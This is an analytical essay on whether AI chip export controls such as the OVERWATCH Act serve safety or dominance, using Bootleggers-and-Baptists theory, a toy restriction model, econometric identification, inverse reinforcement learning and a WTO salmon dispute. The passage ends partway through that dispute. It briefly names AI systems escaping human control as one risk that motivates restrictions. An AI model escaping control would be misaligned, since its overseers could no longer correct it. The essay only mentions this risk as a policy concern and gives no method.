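# Telling Safety from Dominance in the Motives for AI Restrictions

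## Why the same restriction can serve safety or dominance

Governments and companies restrict access to artificial intelligence by refusing to sell the chips that AI systems run on, barring foreigners from particular models, and withholding software that others could copy. The reason they give is usually to prevent harm, such as accidents, misuse, or AI systems escaping human control, or to stay ahead of a competitor. Many give both reasons, and an outsider who looks only at the restriction often cannot tell which one motivated it.

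The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill before the United States Congress, illustrates the problem. It would stop Nvidia, the American designer of most of the world's advanced AI chips, from selling its Blackwell chips to China and several other countries for at least 18 months. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The US government still allows Nvidia's H200 chips, which are one generation older, into China case by case.

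Suppose two legislators vote for the same restriction on AI chips. One fears that wider access to chips makes it more likely that somebody will train a model that helps build a biological weapon, or a model that nobody can control. The other isn't worried about those risks and simply wants American companies and armed forces to stay ahead. Both can vote yes without misrepresenting their motives. The Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) shows much of this range among the bill's actual sponsors. Senator Jim Banks wants "continued American AI dominance". Senator Elizabeth Warren worries that China copies American technology and then "puts us out of business". Senator Catherine Cortez Masto warns that AI tools in the wrong hands could do as much damage as conventional weapons, and in the same statement wants the United States to stay at the forefront of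 the race.

An AI chip is a processor built for the large amount of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. Capability is hard to write into law, so officials often use the amount of computation in training as a proxy. A 2025 US rule set the frontier at 10²⁶ operations, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

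An export control is a legal rule that requires the government's permission, called a licence, before goods, software or know-how are transferred to foreign countries or persons. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) lists weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, among the things the United States controls. The controls also cover intangible items such as source code and unpublished technical data, as Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes.

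An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot recall it after release. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) describes bills in Congress that would have stopped American companies from releasing such models, to "keep American AI out of China's hands". Someone mainly worried about terrorists running the models on rented servers could have supported the same bills.

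### Safety, dominance and national security

The safety motive is the aim of preventing accidents, misuse or loss of control, no matter who would cause or suffer them. For example, a person who fears AI-designed pathogens has reason to fear them from a laboratory in Texas as well as from one in Shenzhen.

The dominance motive is the aim of keeping or widening a military, economic or technological advantage over others. The term is neutral, since people can want an advantage for good or bad reasons. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* quotes an unusually pure example from Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under President Biden, who said of China, "No way are we going to let them catch up."

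National security can involve both safety and dominance. When a government denies a rival's army better targeting software, it may prevent deaths, and it also protects its own military edge. American law makes that edge part of security itself. The export control statute in the U.S. Code says that national security "requires that the United States maintain its leadership" in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. Under that definition, a shrinking lead is a security problem even before anyone has built a weapon or had an accident. Similar thinking shaped Cold War controls. Phenomenal World's *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America*, an essay on a history by Mario Daniels and John Krige, describes those controls as a way of securing "strategic lead-times over the Soviet Union".

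A contributor to Issues in Science and Technology's *Export Control as National Security Policy* argues that national security is less about people's safety than about "the maintenance and expansion of state power". That seems too sweeping, since a population can be safer because a hostile army lacks some weapon. But an official who invokes national security hasn't yet shown whether the motive is safety or dominance. It helps to ask what the official fears. Fear of an attack or an accident is closer to a safety motive, while fear of a rival catching up is closer to a dominance motive.

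The Senate version of the OVERWATCH Act sets separate conditions for safety and dominance. For advanced chips that it does not ban outright, the Commerce Department would have to certify that the buyer will not support an adversary's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, and that the sale will not hurt America's lead in technology. A Chinese company that wanted chips for a better shopping assistant might meet the first condition and still fail the second.

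### Why watching the restriction is often not enough

Two explanations are observationally equivalent when they predict the same observable behaviour, so observing that behaviour cannot decide between them. Suppose a neighbour shuts her window every night in winter, and you wonder whether she dislikes the cold or the traffic noise. Both explanations fit the closed window. You could tell on a warm, noisy evening, when she would shut it only if the noise bothered her.

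Chip bans work the same way, and a very different bill offers a case like the warm evening. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction of AI data centres, the warehouses of chips where companies train and run models. It is unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). The findings in the Senate text (Sanders, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*) include AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. The bill would also ban the export of American chips to AI data centres, or for large-scale AI training, in any country without laws comparable to the safeguards it demands at home.

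The Sanders bill and the OVERWATCH Act would both block the sale of a Blackwell chip to a data centre in Shanghai, assuming China lacks the laws that Sanders has in mind, so that sale alone doesn't distinguish them. But the Sanders bill would also block exports to friendly countries that lacked such laws, and it would stop construction of new data centres in the United States. The OVERWATCH Act would speed up exports to allies without restricting data centres in the United States.

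Safety isn't the only motive behind the Sanders bill either. Its moratorium would end only after Congress had also passed laws on union jobs, electricity bills and the sharing of AI wealth.

### Bootleggers, Baptists and the chip coalition

Motives for AI restrictions are usually mixed. A legislator can fear engineered pandemics and also want jobs in Ohio. Some people think a lead in AI held by careful actors is a means to safety, so for them safety and dominance are hard to separate. A law also needs a majority, so its motives include those of everyone who had to agree to it.

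The economist Bruce Yandle gave the classic account of this in 1983, when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency. While reviewing regulations in the 1970s, he had noticed that companies did not always oppose costly rules, and that some were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of them. *Bootleggers and Baptists* explains this using the example of laws that closed American bars on Sundays. Baptists argued publicly for these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because they stood to profit when their competitors were closed one day a week.

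Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle added a point that is very useful for detecting motives. Baptists care most about the principle of a rule, but bootleggers usually support it for its details. A Baptist would be happy with a ban on Sunday *drinking*, but a bootlegger would hate it, since he wants fewer sellers and just as many drinkers. Yandle's main example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required costly scrubbers (devices that clean smoke) on every new coal-fired power plant, whether or not the plant burned dirty coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of dirty, high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, because their western competitors' cleaner coal had lost its selling point.

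The coalition behind American chip controls has a similar makeup. In *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, the blogger siliconranch, who works on such controls, counts three groups in it: AI researchers who care only about safety, China hawks, and protectionists. These groups roughly match the supporters of the House version of the OVERWATCH Act listed in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025). FDD Action, a hawkish advocacy group, talks about China's military and intelligence services. Oren Cass of American Compass, an economic-nationalist think tank, talks about an "enormous lead" that corporations might sell off for short-term profit. The third supporter, Americans for Responsible Innovation, campaigns for safeguards on AI.

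That third group mostly doesn't talk about catastrophic risk, though one would expect it to. Its president, Brad Carson, praised the bill for protecting national security and "reinforcing American leadership in AI", and when the Senate took up the chip bills in July 2026, Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, quoted him again on American leadership and the risk to it. Carson may think about the issue that way, or he may be choosing arguments that suit his audience. A later review of Yandle's theory, *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), finds that the moral arguments that win vary dramatically from one administration to the next, and Winter-Levy reports that many Republicans regard AI safety as an offshoot of a progressive agenda to censor speech. So although Yandle described self-interested groups using moral language, people in Washington in 2026 who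 worry about safety have some reason to use the language of dominance. That language is weak evidence of anyone's motive, because even Nvidia, on the other side, uses it. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds AI export controls* quotes the company's complaint that an earlier set of rules would "only weaken America's global competitiveness".

The details of a restriction are better evidence of motive, as Yandle would predict. The GAIN AI Act, proposed in 2025, would have made chip companies satisfy American demand before shipping to countries under arms embargoes. Amazon, Microsoft and the AI company Anthropic backed it and Nvidia opposed it, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*. Amazon and Microsoft buy huge numbers of chips, and the law would have given them priority over buyers in those countries. Carson and Cass (2025), in *Letter to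 Congress Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, urged Congress to "serve American buyers first". This priority leaves fewer chips for China while supply is short, so a safety advocate could support it in good conscience. But once American buyers have all they want, the rule stops no shipments, even though a chip in the wrong hands is as dangerous as before, so this detail serves Yandle's "bootleggers", who profit from the restriction, rather than safety.

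Zilan Qian's essay against calling export controls "AI safety" prompted siliconranch's post, which borrows a saying from Qian, "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's position shapes what they believe. American researchers, siliconranch thinks, often assume without noticing that the United States or a group of democracies should control powerful AI. A Chinese researcher with the same fear of extinction may see no reason to agree. Likewise, a cloud executive who needs more chips can sincerely come to believe that chips in China are a menace. So even honest testimony about motives would not settle the matter, because people are poor judges of their own motives.

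### Whether motive matters

Some people would say that motives aren't worth sorting out, because a chip ban's effect on the odds of a catastrophe doesn't depend on them. In the same way, the Sunday law shuts the bars whatever the bootlegger's motive. siliconranch roughly agrees, holding that the political character of export controls "does not detract from their safety value".

Judging a restriction by its effects has merit, because motives are hard to establish and a selfish supporter doesn't make a good rule bad. But effects are hard to establish too. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who worry about AI catastrophe write, the user alesziegler asked whether the recent loosening of chip controls was bad for humanity, and could not make sense of the arguments that it was. Most of the effects also lie in the future. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining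 chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI further. If that is right, the controls delay China, and the value of that delay depends on what the country imposing them does in the meantime.

Knowing the motive behind a restriction helps predict what the restrictor will do next. Suppose two officials are in charge of the same ban, and China adopts strict safety rules and lets foreign inspectors check them. The official who feared misuse and accidents has lost the main reason for the ban, while the one who wanted to stay ahead has as much reason as before and will probably find a new justification. Motive also affects whether a government has reason to keep its promises. If Washington tells a friendly country that it can keep buying chips as long as it guards them well, and its motive is safety, it has reason to keep its word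 while the chips are well guarded. If its motive is dominance, it has reason to break its word as soon as the country becomes a competitor.

There is some evidence for both worries. Yandle's 1983 essay warned that a rule born of a hard-won political bargain is hard to undo when "the Baptists and the bootleggers vote together." *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) studies CoCom, through which the United States and its allies coordinated their Cold War export controls, and finds that even a small set of controls grows over time. Growth alone doesn't reveal a motive, since new dangers also call for new controls. As for promises, CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* warns that governments now negotiate over controls in trade deals, which risks the controls' long-term credibility. After Washington abruptly imposed and then removed controls on two Anthropic models in 2026, CEPA's *Mythos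 Danger False Alarm* judged that customers abroad were right to doubt American reliability.

Countries targeted by restrictions also try to predict what the restricting country will do, and they act on those predictions. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that after the chip bills moved forward in July 2026, the Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. An embassy would say that whether the motive was safety or dominance. Still, a country that suspects dominance has less reason to cooperate on anything else. Winter-Levy reports the worry that countries such as India and the United Arab Emirates, which participate tentatively in joint AI safety work, could drop out if the United States cut their access to chips and models. siliconranch thinks such fears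 are overstated, because different organisations handle the controls and the cooperation, and some safety talks with China have succeeded while the controls were in force. It remains unclear how much suspicion reduces cooperation.

A restriction's effects determine whether it is good. Motive still matters, because any estimate of those effects includes a guess about how the restrictor will behave later. However, restrictions outlive the people who wrote them, so the interests that have grown up around a rule may predict its future better than its first sponsor's intentions.

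### Seven tests

An observer can therefore learn about motive only where the two aims would lead to different behaviour. Not every change in a restriction helps to distinguish them. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported in November that spying allegations had made Congress more likely to pass the chip bills, although the allegations changed neither what the chips can do nor how far Chinese chipmakers lag. The following features are more informative.

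- Fit is how closely a restriction's scope matches the danger it names, neither leaving out equal dangers nor covering harmless things. A ban aimed at AI training that also caught games consoles would fit badly.
- Like treatment is whether the restrictor treats equal dangers equally, including those that it and its allies pose. The Sanders bill would stop data centre construction in Virginia as well as chip sales to Shanghai.
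- Threat response is how a restriction changes when the danger changes and the rivalry does not. A government might reopen access to a model after engineers fix the flaw that made it useful to hackers.
- Rivalry response is how a restriction changes when a competitor's position changes and the danger does not. An example would be a limit on chip exports that rises whenever the Chinese company Huawei makes a better chip, so that the gap stays the same.
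- Price is whether the restrictor will lift the restriction in exchange for money or an unrelated concession. A government that drops a chip ban in return for soybean purchases probably didn't think the chips were very dangerous.
- The exit condition is what the target would have to do or accept for the restriction to end. Under the Sanders bill a country could pass comparable laws, whereas the House version of the OVERWATCH Act lists China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro regime in Venezuela by name.
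- Use of the lead is whether a restrictor spends the time it gains on safety, for instance by slowing its own work. The Senate version of the OVERWATCH Act would have the Commerce Department write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" for winning the race against China, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026).

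## When behaviour reveals a motive and when it cannot

A restriction that fits both a safety motive and a dominance motive today may stop fitting one of them when circumstances change, depending on what changes. A small model with made-up numbers can illustrate this, though real governments don't set policy by solving equations.

### A restrictor's choice in numbers

Suppose a government is deciding how strictly to limit exports of AI chips, with strictness r, where 0 means no limit and higher numbers mean tighter limits. Each unit of strictness prevents harm T and brings competitive gain R. The government puts a weight w, between 0 and 1, on safety and 1 − w on dominance. If w = 1, it cares only about safety, and if w = 0, it cares only about dominance.

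Strictness also has costs, such as lost sales and annoyed allies. The model sets the cost at cr²/2, where c is a fixed number, so doubling the strictness quadruples the cost. The government picks the r that maximises

(wT + (1 − w)R)r − cr²/2

To find that r, compare what a little more strictness brings with what it costs. An extra unit always brings wT + (1 − w)R. It costs cr, which rises as the limit tightens. The government should keep tightening until the two are equal, which happens at

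r = (wT + (1 − w)R)/c

Now let T and R both be 6 and c be 10. Any weighted average of 6 and 6 is 6, so r is 0.6 for every value of w, and even an observer who measured the strictness perfectly could learn nothing about the motive from it.

Next, suppose engineers find a fix that removes most of the danger, so T falls to 2 while R stays at 6. A government that cares only about safety relaxes the limit to 0.2, one that cares only about dominance leaves it at 0.6, and one that weights the two equally sets it at 0.4. The table covers two more situations.

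| What happens | T | R | r if only safety matters | r with equal weights | r if only dominance matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Danger falls | 2 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Rivalry grows | 6 | 9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Both grow together | 9 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The row where only the danger falls is the threat-response test, and the row where only the rivalry grows is the rivalry-response test. In both, the observer can infer the motive from the strictness. After the fix, for example, r = 0.6 − 0.4w, so a limit of 0.5 would imply that the government puts a quarter of the weight on safety.

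The limit before the fix is still useful because a real observer wouldn't know c. From the later limit of 0.4 alone, the observer couldn't tell a government with equal weights and c = 10 from one that cares only about dominance and has c = 15. The earlier limit of 0.6 shows that c is 10, which leaves only equal weights. The observer therefore needs both limits to identify the motive.

### When danger and rivalry move together

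In the last row of the table, danger and rivalry both rise to 9, and every government tightens to 0.9. This is common in AI because the same abilities often make a model both dangerous and valuable. If a Chinese laboratory releases a model that is much better at finding flaws in software, an American official who fears cyberattacks will want tighter limits, and so will one who fears that American companies will lose customers.

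In this model, a restriction that tightens just after a rival makes progress reveals a dominance motive only if that progress made the rival more competitive without making it more dangerous. People often infer dominance from the timing alone.

Even when danger and rivalry diverge, they may diverge only slightly. Suppose the engineers' fix lowers T only from 6 to 5.5. The limit then falls to 0.55 if only safety matters and stays at 0.6 if only dominance matters. Strictness is hard to measure, and an error of 0.02 would shift the estimate of w by 0.4. If the fix instead lowered T to 2, the same error would shift the estimate by only 0.05.

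An observer should look for episodes in which either the apparent danger of a technology or the rivalry between countries changed a lot while the other hardly changed. A serious accident in an American laboratory could show that a technology is more dangerous than people thought, without helping any rival. A Chinese company's success in selling AI tools to advertisers would increase the rivalry but have little effect on the danger.

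### Rainfall and mazes

Economists worked on the same problem in the 1940s. Koopmans (1949) explains it with supply and demand in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*. Each day's price and quantity in a market mark the point where the supply curve crosses the demand curve. If both curves keep shifting for reasons nobody records, no number of observations will show the slope of either one.

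Now suppose the market is for a crop, and rainfall affects how much farmers supply but not how much people want to buy. As rainfall shifts the supply curve, the crossing points trace out the demand curve. The method works only if rainfall affects supply and the market doesn't affect rainfall.

A change in danger can serve the same purpose as the rain, as long as it doesn't come from the rivalry or from the restriction itself. For example, if a chip ban has made a rival's models less dangerous by limiting their computing power, a worried official has no reason to lift it, since the danger would come back, so keeping the ban isn't evidence of a dominance motive.

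Koopmans and Reiersøl (1950) stated the problem in general form in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*. A "structure", in their terms, is one complete account of how hidden quantities produce the data. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they generate exactly the same distribution of observed variables. A hidden quantity is identified if it has the same value in every structure equivalent to the true one. When T always equals R, w can take any value from 0 to 1 without changing r, so w isn't identified. More data would not help, because their definition already assumes perfect knowledge of the distribution of observed variables.

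Computer scientists have run into the problem as well. In reinforcement learning, a program receives numerical rewards and learns to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from the behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this field alongside the branch of economics that infers people's preferences from their choices over time, and they name identification as a problem for both. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that a standard model in each field is equivalent to the other, with suitable scaling.

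Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), an early paper in the field, describes the many rewards that would make a given behaviour the best one available. A reward qualifies if no other action would do better under it in the long run, a condition that can be written as a list of inequalities. A reward of zero for everything always qualifies, since an agent that doesn't care about anything has no reason to behave differently.

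As a rule of thumb for choosing among the candidates, Ng and Russell suggest preferring the reward that makes the observed behaviour look most clearly better than the alternatives. Political commentators do something similar when they settle on the motive that makes a government's decision look most purposeful. This may be a sensible way to guess, but it adds no evidence.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked what an observer gains from watching the same agent in several environments. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may want only x, or it may also like another square, y, and pass through it whenever doing so adds no steps. Both explanations fit everything the agent does in that maze.

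The observer then moves the walls. In one new maze, the agent's path shows that it values y. In another, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y, which shows roughly how much it values y relative to x. If the observer can build any environment, the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of squares. When Amin and Singh simulated agents on a grid of 100 squares with rewards between 0 and 10, even the best single-maze method misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5.

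An observer cannot change a government's circumstances to see how it responds, and so has to wait for events to change them. The change also has to be large enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove for one common type of model that observing behaviour in two environments is enough to recover the reward, up to an added constant, provided that the environments differ in the right way. If they are nearly alike, small measurement errors can make the recovered reward badly wrong, as happens when T falls only to 5.5.

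Unlike the agent in the maze, a government has opponents. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) points out that in strategic settings an agent's behaviour depends on what others do as well as on its own reward. For instance, a government that cares only about safety might keep a ban after the danger has passed because it hopes to trade the ban for an inspection agreement. An observer who ignored the negotiations would mistake its motive for dominance.

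### When a lead counts as safety

Some of the ambiguity in the maze remains after any number of experiments. Amin and Singh show that multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes what an agent does, just as counting your money in cents instead of dollars makes no difference. They reasonably treat such rewards as the same goal in different units. But in the case of AI restrictions, motives that really differ can look like the same goal in different units.

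This happens because of the lead-as-safety argument, the claim that a technological lead in the right hands is itself a means to safety. Many people who work on AI policy hold some version of it, and Anthropic has argued for keeping a lead. If they are right, a rival's advance is a danger in its own right, apart from anything in T. Let k be the weight of that danger. The strictness becomes

r = (w(T + kR) + (1 − w)R)/c

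Now compare two governments. The cautious one cares only about safety and thinks a rival's advance is very dangerous, so w = 1 and k = 2, and its c is 15. The competitive one puts two thirds of its weight on dominance and sees no danger in a rival's advance as such, so w = 1/3 and k = 0, and its c is 5. Put these numbers into the formula and both governments choose

r = (T + 2R)/15

The two governments choose the same restrictions at every level of danger T and rivalry R. If the danger falls, both relax their restrictions by the same amount. If the rivalry grows from 6 to 9 while the danger stays at 6, both tighten them from 1.2 to 1.6, so even a government that cares only about safety responds to rivalry. A third government, with w = 2/3, k = 1.5 and c = 10, would also choose the same restrictions.

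The cautious government maximises three times what the competitive government maximises. This is the same goal in different units when it comes to strictness, so the two will choose the same strictness however danger or rivalry changes. The only difference is that the cautious government wants the lead for the time it provides, while the competitive government wants the lead itself.

To tell the two governments apart, an observer needs to look at a different decision: how each one uses the time. Using a lead for safety means giving some of it up, for example by delaying a model until its developers have tested it properly, or by moving chips and researchers from building stronger models to making existing ones safer. The cautious government wants a lead so that it can do this, while the competitive government sees it as a loss. So when a restrictor makes this argument, the evidence to look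 for is how it uses its lead.

The best case for the argument starts from the fact that somebody will be ahead in AI. If two rivals are level and one stops to fix a problem, the other will then have the most capable models. A developer two years ahead can stop for a year and still be in front.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, make this case for the United States. They put the American lead over China at about eight months and think tighter controls and better security could extend it to more than two years. The extra time would let Americans prepare for dangerous AI and give them more leverage in negotiations over AI risks. They specify some of the preparation, including using AI to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers can exploit them. They expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's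 Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which at the time of writing left about four months for that work.

The main objection is that a lead makes people safer only if its holder uses it to slow down, and the holder always has a reason to wait. Slowing down lets the rival catch up, which on this argument is itself a danger, so the holder may never think the time is right. The lead can also disappear during the wait. Fist and colleagues admit that even a lead of over two years would be fragile, because somebody could steal the leading model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work. They also expect dangerous capabilities to spread widely eventually, since developers may need ten times less computation each year to reach the same level. A rival can make the same argument about its own lead, and if both sides act on it, neither gets the period of slower development that was supposed to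 justify the lead.

This objection is strong against a restrictor who never explains what the time is for, but weaker against one who names in advance the conditions for slowing down and then keeps to them. Fist and colleagues propose part of this. They want the government to define when AI systems that do AI research become too risky and, once systems reach that point, to encourage companies to move resources away from the most dangerous work. But they do not recommend that anyone commit to carrying out a particular set of guidelines.

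If a government hasn't used its lead to slow down, that doesn't prove a dominance motive either. A cautious government might sensibly save its lead until the danger is close. It might also be unable to use a lead that belongs to private companies, and Fist and colleagues say that the US government currently lacks the institutions to coordinate a slowdown. A restrictor's behaviour therefore reveals the most about its motive when its own conditions for slowing down have been met and it has the power to act.

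The model has to allow for values of k other than 0, because many people sincerely believe that a rival's advance is dangerous. Assuming that k is 0 would make threat response and rivalry response work again, but that does not justify the assumption. Koopmans and Reiersøl wrote that researchers should choose a model based on what they already know about the subject, not because it makes the quantity they are interested in identifiable.

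### When the restrictor is wrong about the danger

In the model, T is the restrictor's estimate of the danger. Outsiders usually can't see that estimate, and it may be wrong. Suppose the true danger falls from 6 to 2 but the officials don't believe it, perhaps because of secret intelligence or because they distrust the engineers who announced the fix. If they care only about safety, they will keep the limit at 0.6, as would a government that cared only about dominance.

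More observations don't necessarily reveal a motive. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied an observer who knows neither what a person wants nor how well the person reasons. They prove that any behaviour fits any goal if the observer can assume a suitable pattern of bad reasoning. For example, somebody who always loses at chess may be a poor player who wants to win or an excellent player who wants to lose.

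Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the odd ones either, because for any sensible account of a person there is another, about equally simple, in which the person wants the exact opposite and reasons backwards. Observers therefore need some assumption that doesn't come from the behaviour itself.

In practice, such assumptions are often available. We can reasonably assume that officials roughly believe the risk assessments their own agencies write for internal use, so a leaked or declassified assessment can reveal the T they had in mind. Their other decisions also help. A government that still fears AI-assisted cyberattacks should be paying to protect its own hospitals and power stations from them. If it has stopped paying for that but kept the chip ban, the mistaken-fear explanation becomes much less plausible.

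### When the restrictor knows the tests

A government that knows what observers look for can design a restriction to look like a safety measure, whatever its motive. It can write the law without naming a country, include a reasonable-sounding condition for lifting it, and describe the danger in scientific terms. Koopmans imagines a similar deception in economics, in which a prankster who knows the true supply and demand equations mixes them together and presents the mixtures as the real ones. If the mixtures have the right general form, no amount of data can distinguish them from the true equations.

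Unlike the prankster, a government that imitates a safety motive has to change what it does. In the model, after the danger falls to 2, a government that cares only about dominance gets a net benefit of 1.8 from its preferred limit of 0.6. To pass for a government that cares only about safety, it must relax the limit to 0.2, which reduces its net benefit to 1.0, a loss of 44 percent. If the danger falls only to 5.5, it can pass by relaxing the limit to 0.55, and loses less than 1 percent of its net benefit.

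An actor seeking dominance can easily imitate one seeking safety in the episodes that reveal little about motive anyway. An observer should therefore put more weight on behaviour that a dominance-seeker would be reluctant to copy, such as letting a strong competitor buy chips again once the danger has passed. A dominance-seeker gives up almost nothing by stating a safety purpose or by setting an exit condition that the target has no realistic chance of meeting.

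If a dominance-seeker imitated a safety motive perfectly and permanently, the target would hardly need to worry about the difference. But the imitator has a reason to stop when nobody is watching or when the stakes become high enough, so a restrictor's good behaviour in small matters is weaker evidence about what the restrictor will do in a large one.

### When governments change

A state is a coalition, and w is a rough average of what its members want. The average shifts when a new party takes office, and sometimes when a single official resigns. Suppose a government that cares only about safety sets the limit at 0.6 when danger and competitive gain are both 6. It then loses an election to a party that cares only about dominance, and in the same year the danger falls to 2. The limit stays at 0.6 because competitive gain is still 6. Since the state seems to have ignored the fall in danger,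 an observer would probably conclude that its motive had been dominance from the start, even though the first government cared only about safety.

The obvious remedy is to compare a restriction before and after the danger changes under the same administration. But the danger may not change much during a single term in office without the rivalry changing too.

An average also assumes that coalition members compromise, but each may instead be able to block repeal. The restriction then survives a fall in danger because the people who want dominance defend it, and survives a fall in rivalry because the people who want safety defend it. An observer who saw only one of these episodes would attribute the motive of whoever blocked repeal to the whole coalition. Votes, amendments and leaked arguments between departments can show who blocked it.

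### How far one feature should move an observer

Because there are so many ways to be wrong, a single feature should rarely settle the question, but it can still shift the odds. Suppose an observer thinks a chip ban is equally likely to be mainly about safety or mainly about dominance. The danger then falls but the rivalry doesn't, and the government relaxes the ban within a year. The observer guesses that 60 percent of governments with a safety motive would relax the ban in this situation, compared with 20 percent of those with a dominance motive.

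The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of these guesses, called the likelihood ratio, which here is 60 to 20, or 3. Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio, so even odds become 3 to 1 and the probability of a safety motive rises from 50 to 75 percent. Someone who began at 20 percent should move to about 43 percent. The two observers would still disagree about as much as before, because the evidence multiplies both their odds by 3.

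If the government had kept the ban instead, the ratio would have been 40 to 80, and the first observer should have lowered their estimate from 50 to 33 percent. This shift is smaller because even governments with a safety motive are often slow to change a rule.

Imitation weakens the evidence. If dominance-seekers know that people are watching and 40 percent of them would relax the ban to look good, the likelihood ratio drops to 1.5, and the observer's confidence that the motive is safety should rise only to 60 percent.

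Suppose there is no imitation and the law also has a written exit condition, which the observer expects from 80 percent of governments with a safety motive and 60 percent of those with a dominance motive. That would raise the odds of a safety motive from 3:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80 percent, but only if the exit condition and the relaxation of the ban are separate pieces of evidence. If the government relaxed the ban because the exit condition required it to, they are largely the same evidence, and the observer shouldn't count it twice.

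## Food-safety barriers: Australian salmon and American import refusals

Governments restrict food imports to protect health, but foreign producers often suspect them of protecting local businesses instead. Such protectionism is a commercial version of the dominance motive. A tribunal looked for it in Australia's ban on uncooked salmon, and two economists looked for it in records of shipments that American inspectors had refused.

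### Australia's ban on uncooked salmon

In 1975 Australia banned imports of salmon unless the fish had first undergone a treatment likely to stop disease. Canned salmon and sufficiently heated salmon could come in, but fresh, chilled and frozen salmon could not. The diseases don't harm people, but officials feared that germs in imported fish would reach Australian waters, perhaps when an angler used scraps as bait, and infect the country's trout and salmon.

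Canada, a large exporter, took the matter to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets rules for trade between its member governments and judges their disputes. A three-person panel heard the case and published its findings in June 1998 as *Australia – Measures Affecting Importation of Salmon* (1998). Australia appealed, and in October the Appellate Body, which reviewed panels' legal reasoning, ruled in a second WTO report, *Australia* (1998).

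Australia had no commercial salmon farms in 1975, when it imposed the ban later suspected of protecting them. Officials mainly wanted to keep disease away from trout that people caught for sport, though they also had future fish farms in mind. Tasmanian farmers brought in their first commercial harvest, about 20 tons, in 1986–87. Eight years later, Australian production had reached about 6,192 tons. By the time Canada complained, a rule that began with "Baptists", who wanted to prevent disease, had also gained potential "bootleggers", salmon farmers who could profit from reduced competition.

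The Australian quarantine service then studied the risk. In a draft of May 1995, it concluded that Australia should admit wild Pacific salmon caught in the ocean, with heads and guts removed, under certain conditions. But in the final version of December 1996, it recommended keeping the ban. It listed 24 diseases of concern, of which only five had ever been found in adult fish of this kind.

### Bait herring and goldfish

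The WTO's treaty on food safety and animal and plant health lets each member decide how much protection it wants. But under the treaty's version of the like-treatment test, a member may not protect itself much more strictly against one danger than against a comparable one if the difference is arbitrary and results in discrimination or "a disguised restriction on international trade". Canada therefore needed to find something Australia let in that was at least as dangerous as Canadian salmon.

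Canada found two good candidates: whole frozen herring for use as bait, and live ornamental fish, such as goldfish and guppies. Australia admitted the herring without any specific disease controls. It admitted the ornamental fish after an inspection and, for freshwater species, at least 14 days in quarantine, and imported almost 59 million of them between 1988 and 1995.

A salmon fillet can infect a river only through a chain of unlikely events, since most people cook and eat it, but anglers put bait straight into the water. Bait herring carried four of the diseases that Australia said it feared from salmon, and ornamental fish carried five, yet nobody had reported any of these diseases in the wild ocean-caught salmon. James Winton, a scientist advising the WTO panel, ranked live fish as the most dangerous, followed by bait and then the salmon. Another adviser noted that furunculosis, a bacterial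 disease of fish, had reached Australia in imported goldfish.

Australia replied that it hadn't finished assessing the risks of bait and ornamental fish, and that nobody could compare risks without a full assessment of each. The panel agreed that a scientist might need two full assessments to be sure which product was riskier. But the panel's job was to decide whether Canada had offered enough evidence to presume an answer, and whether Australia had rebutted that presumption. Australia had offered no contrary evidence, and its representatives had conceded that the ranking held as a "sweeping generalization".

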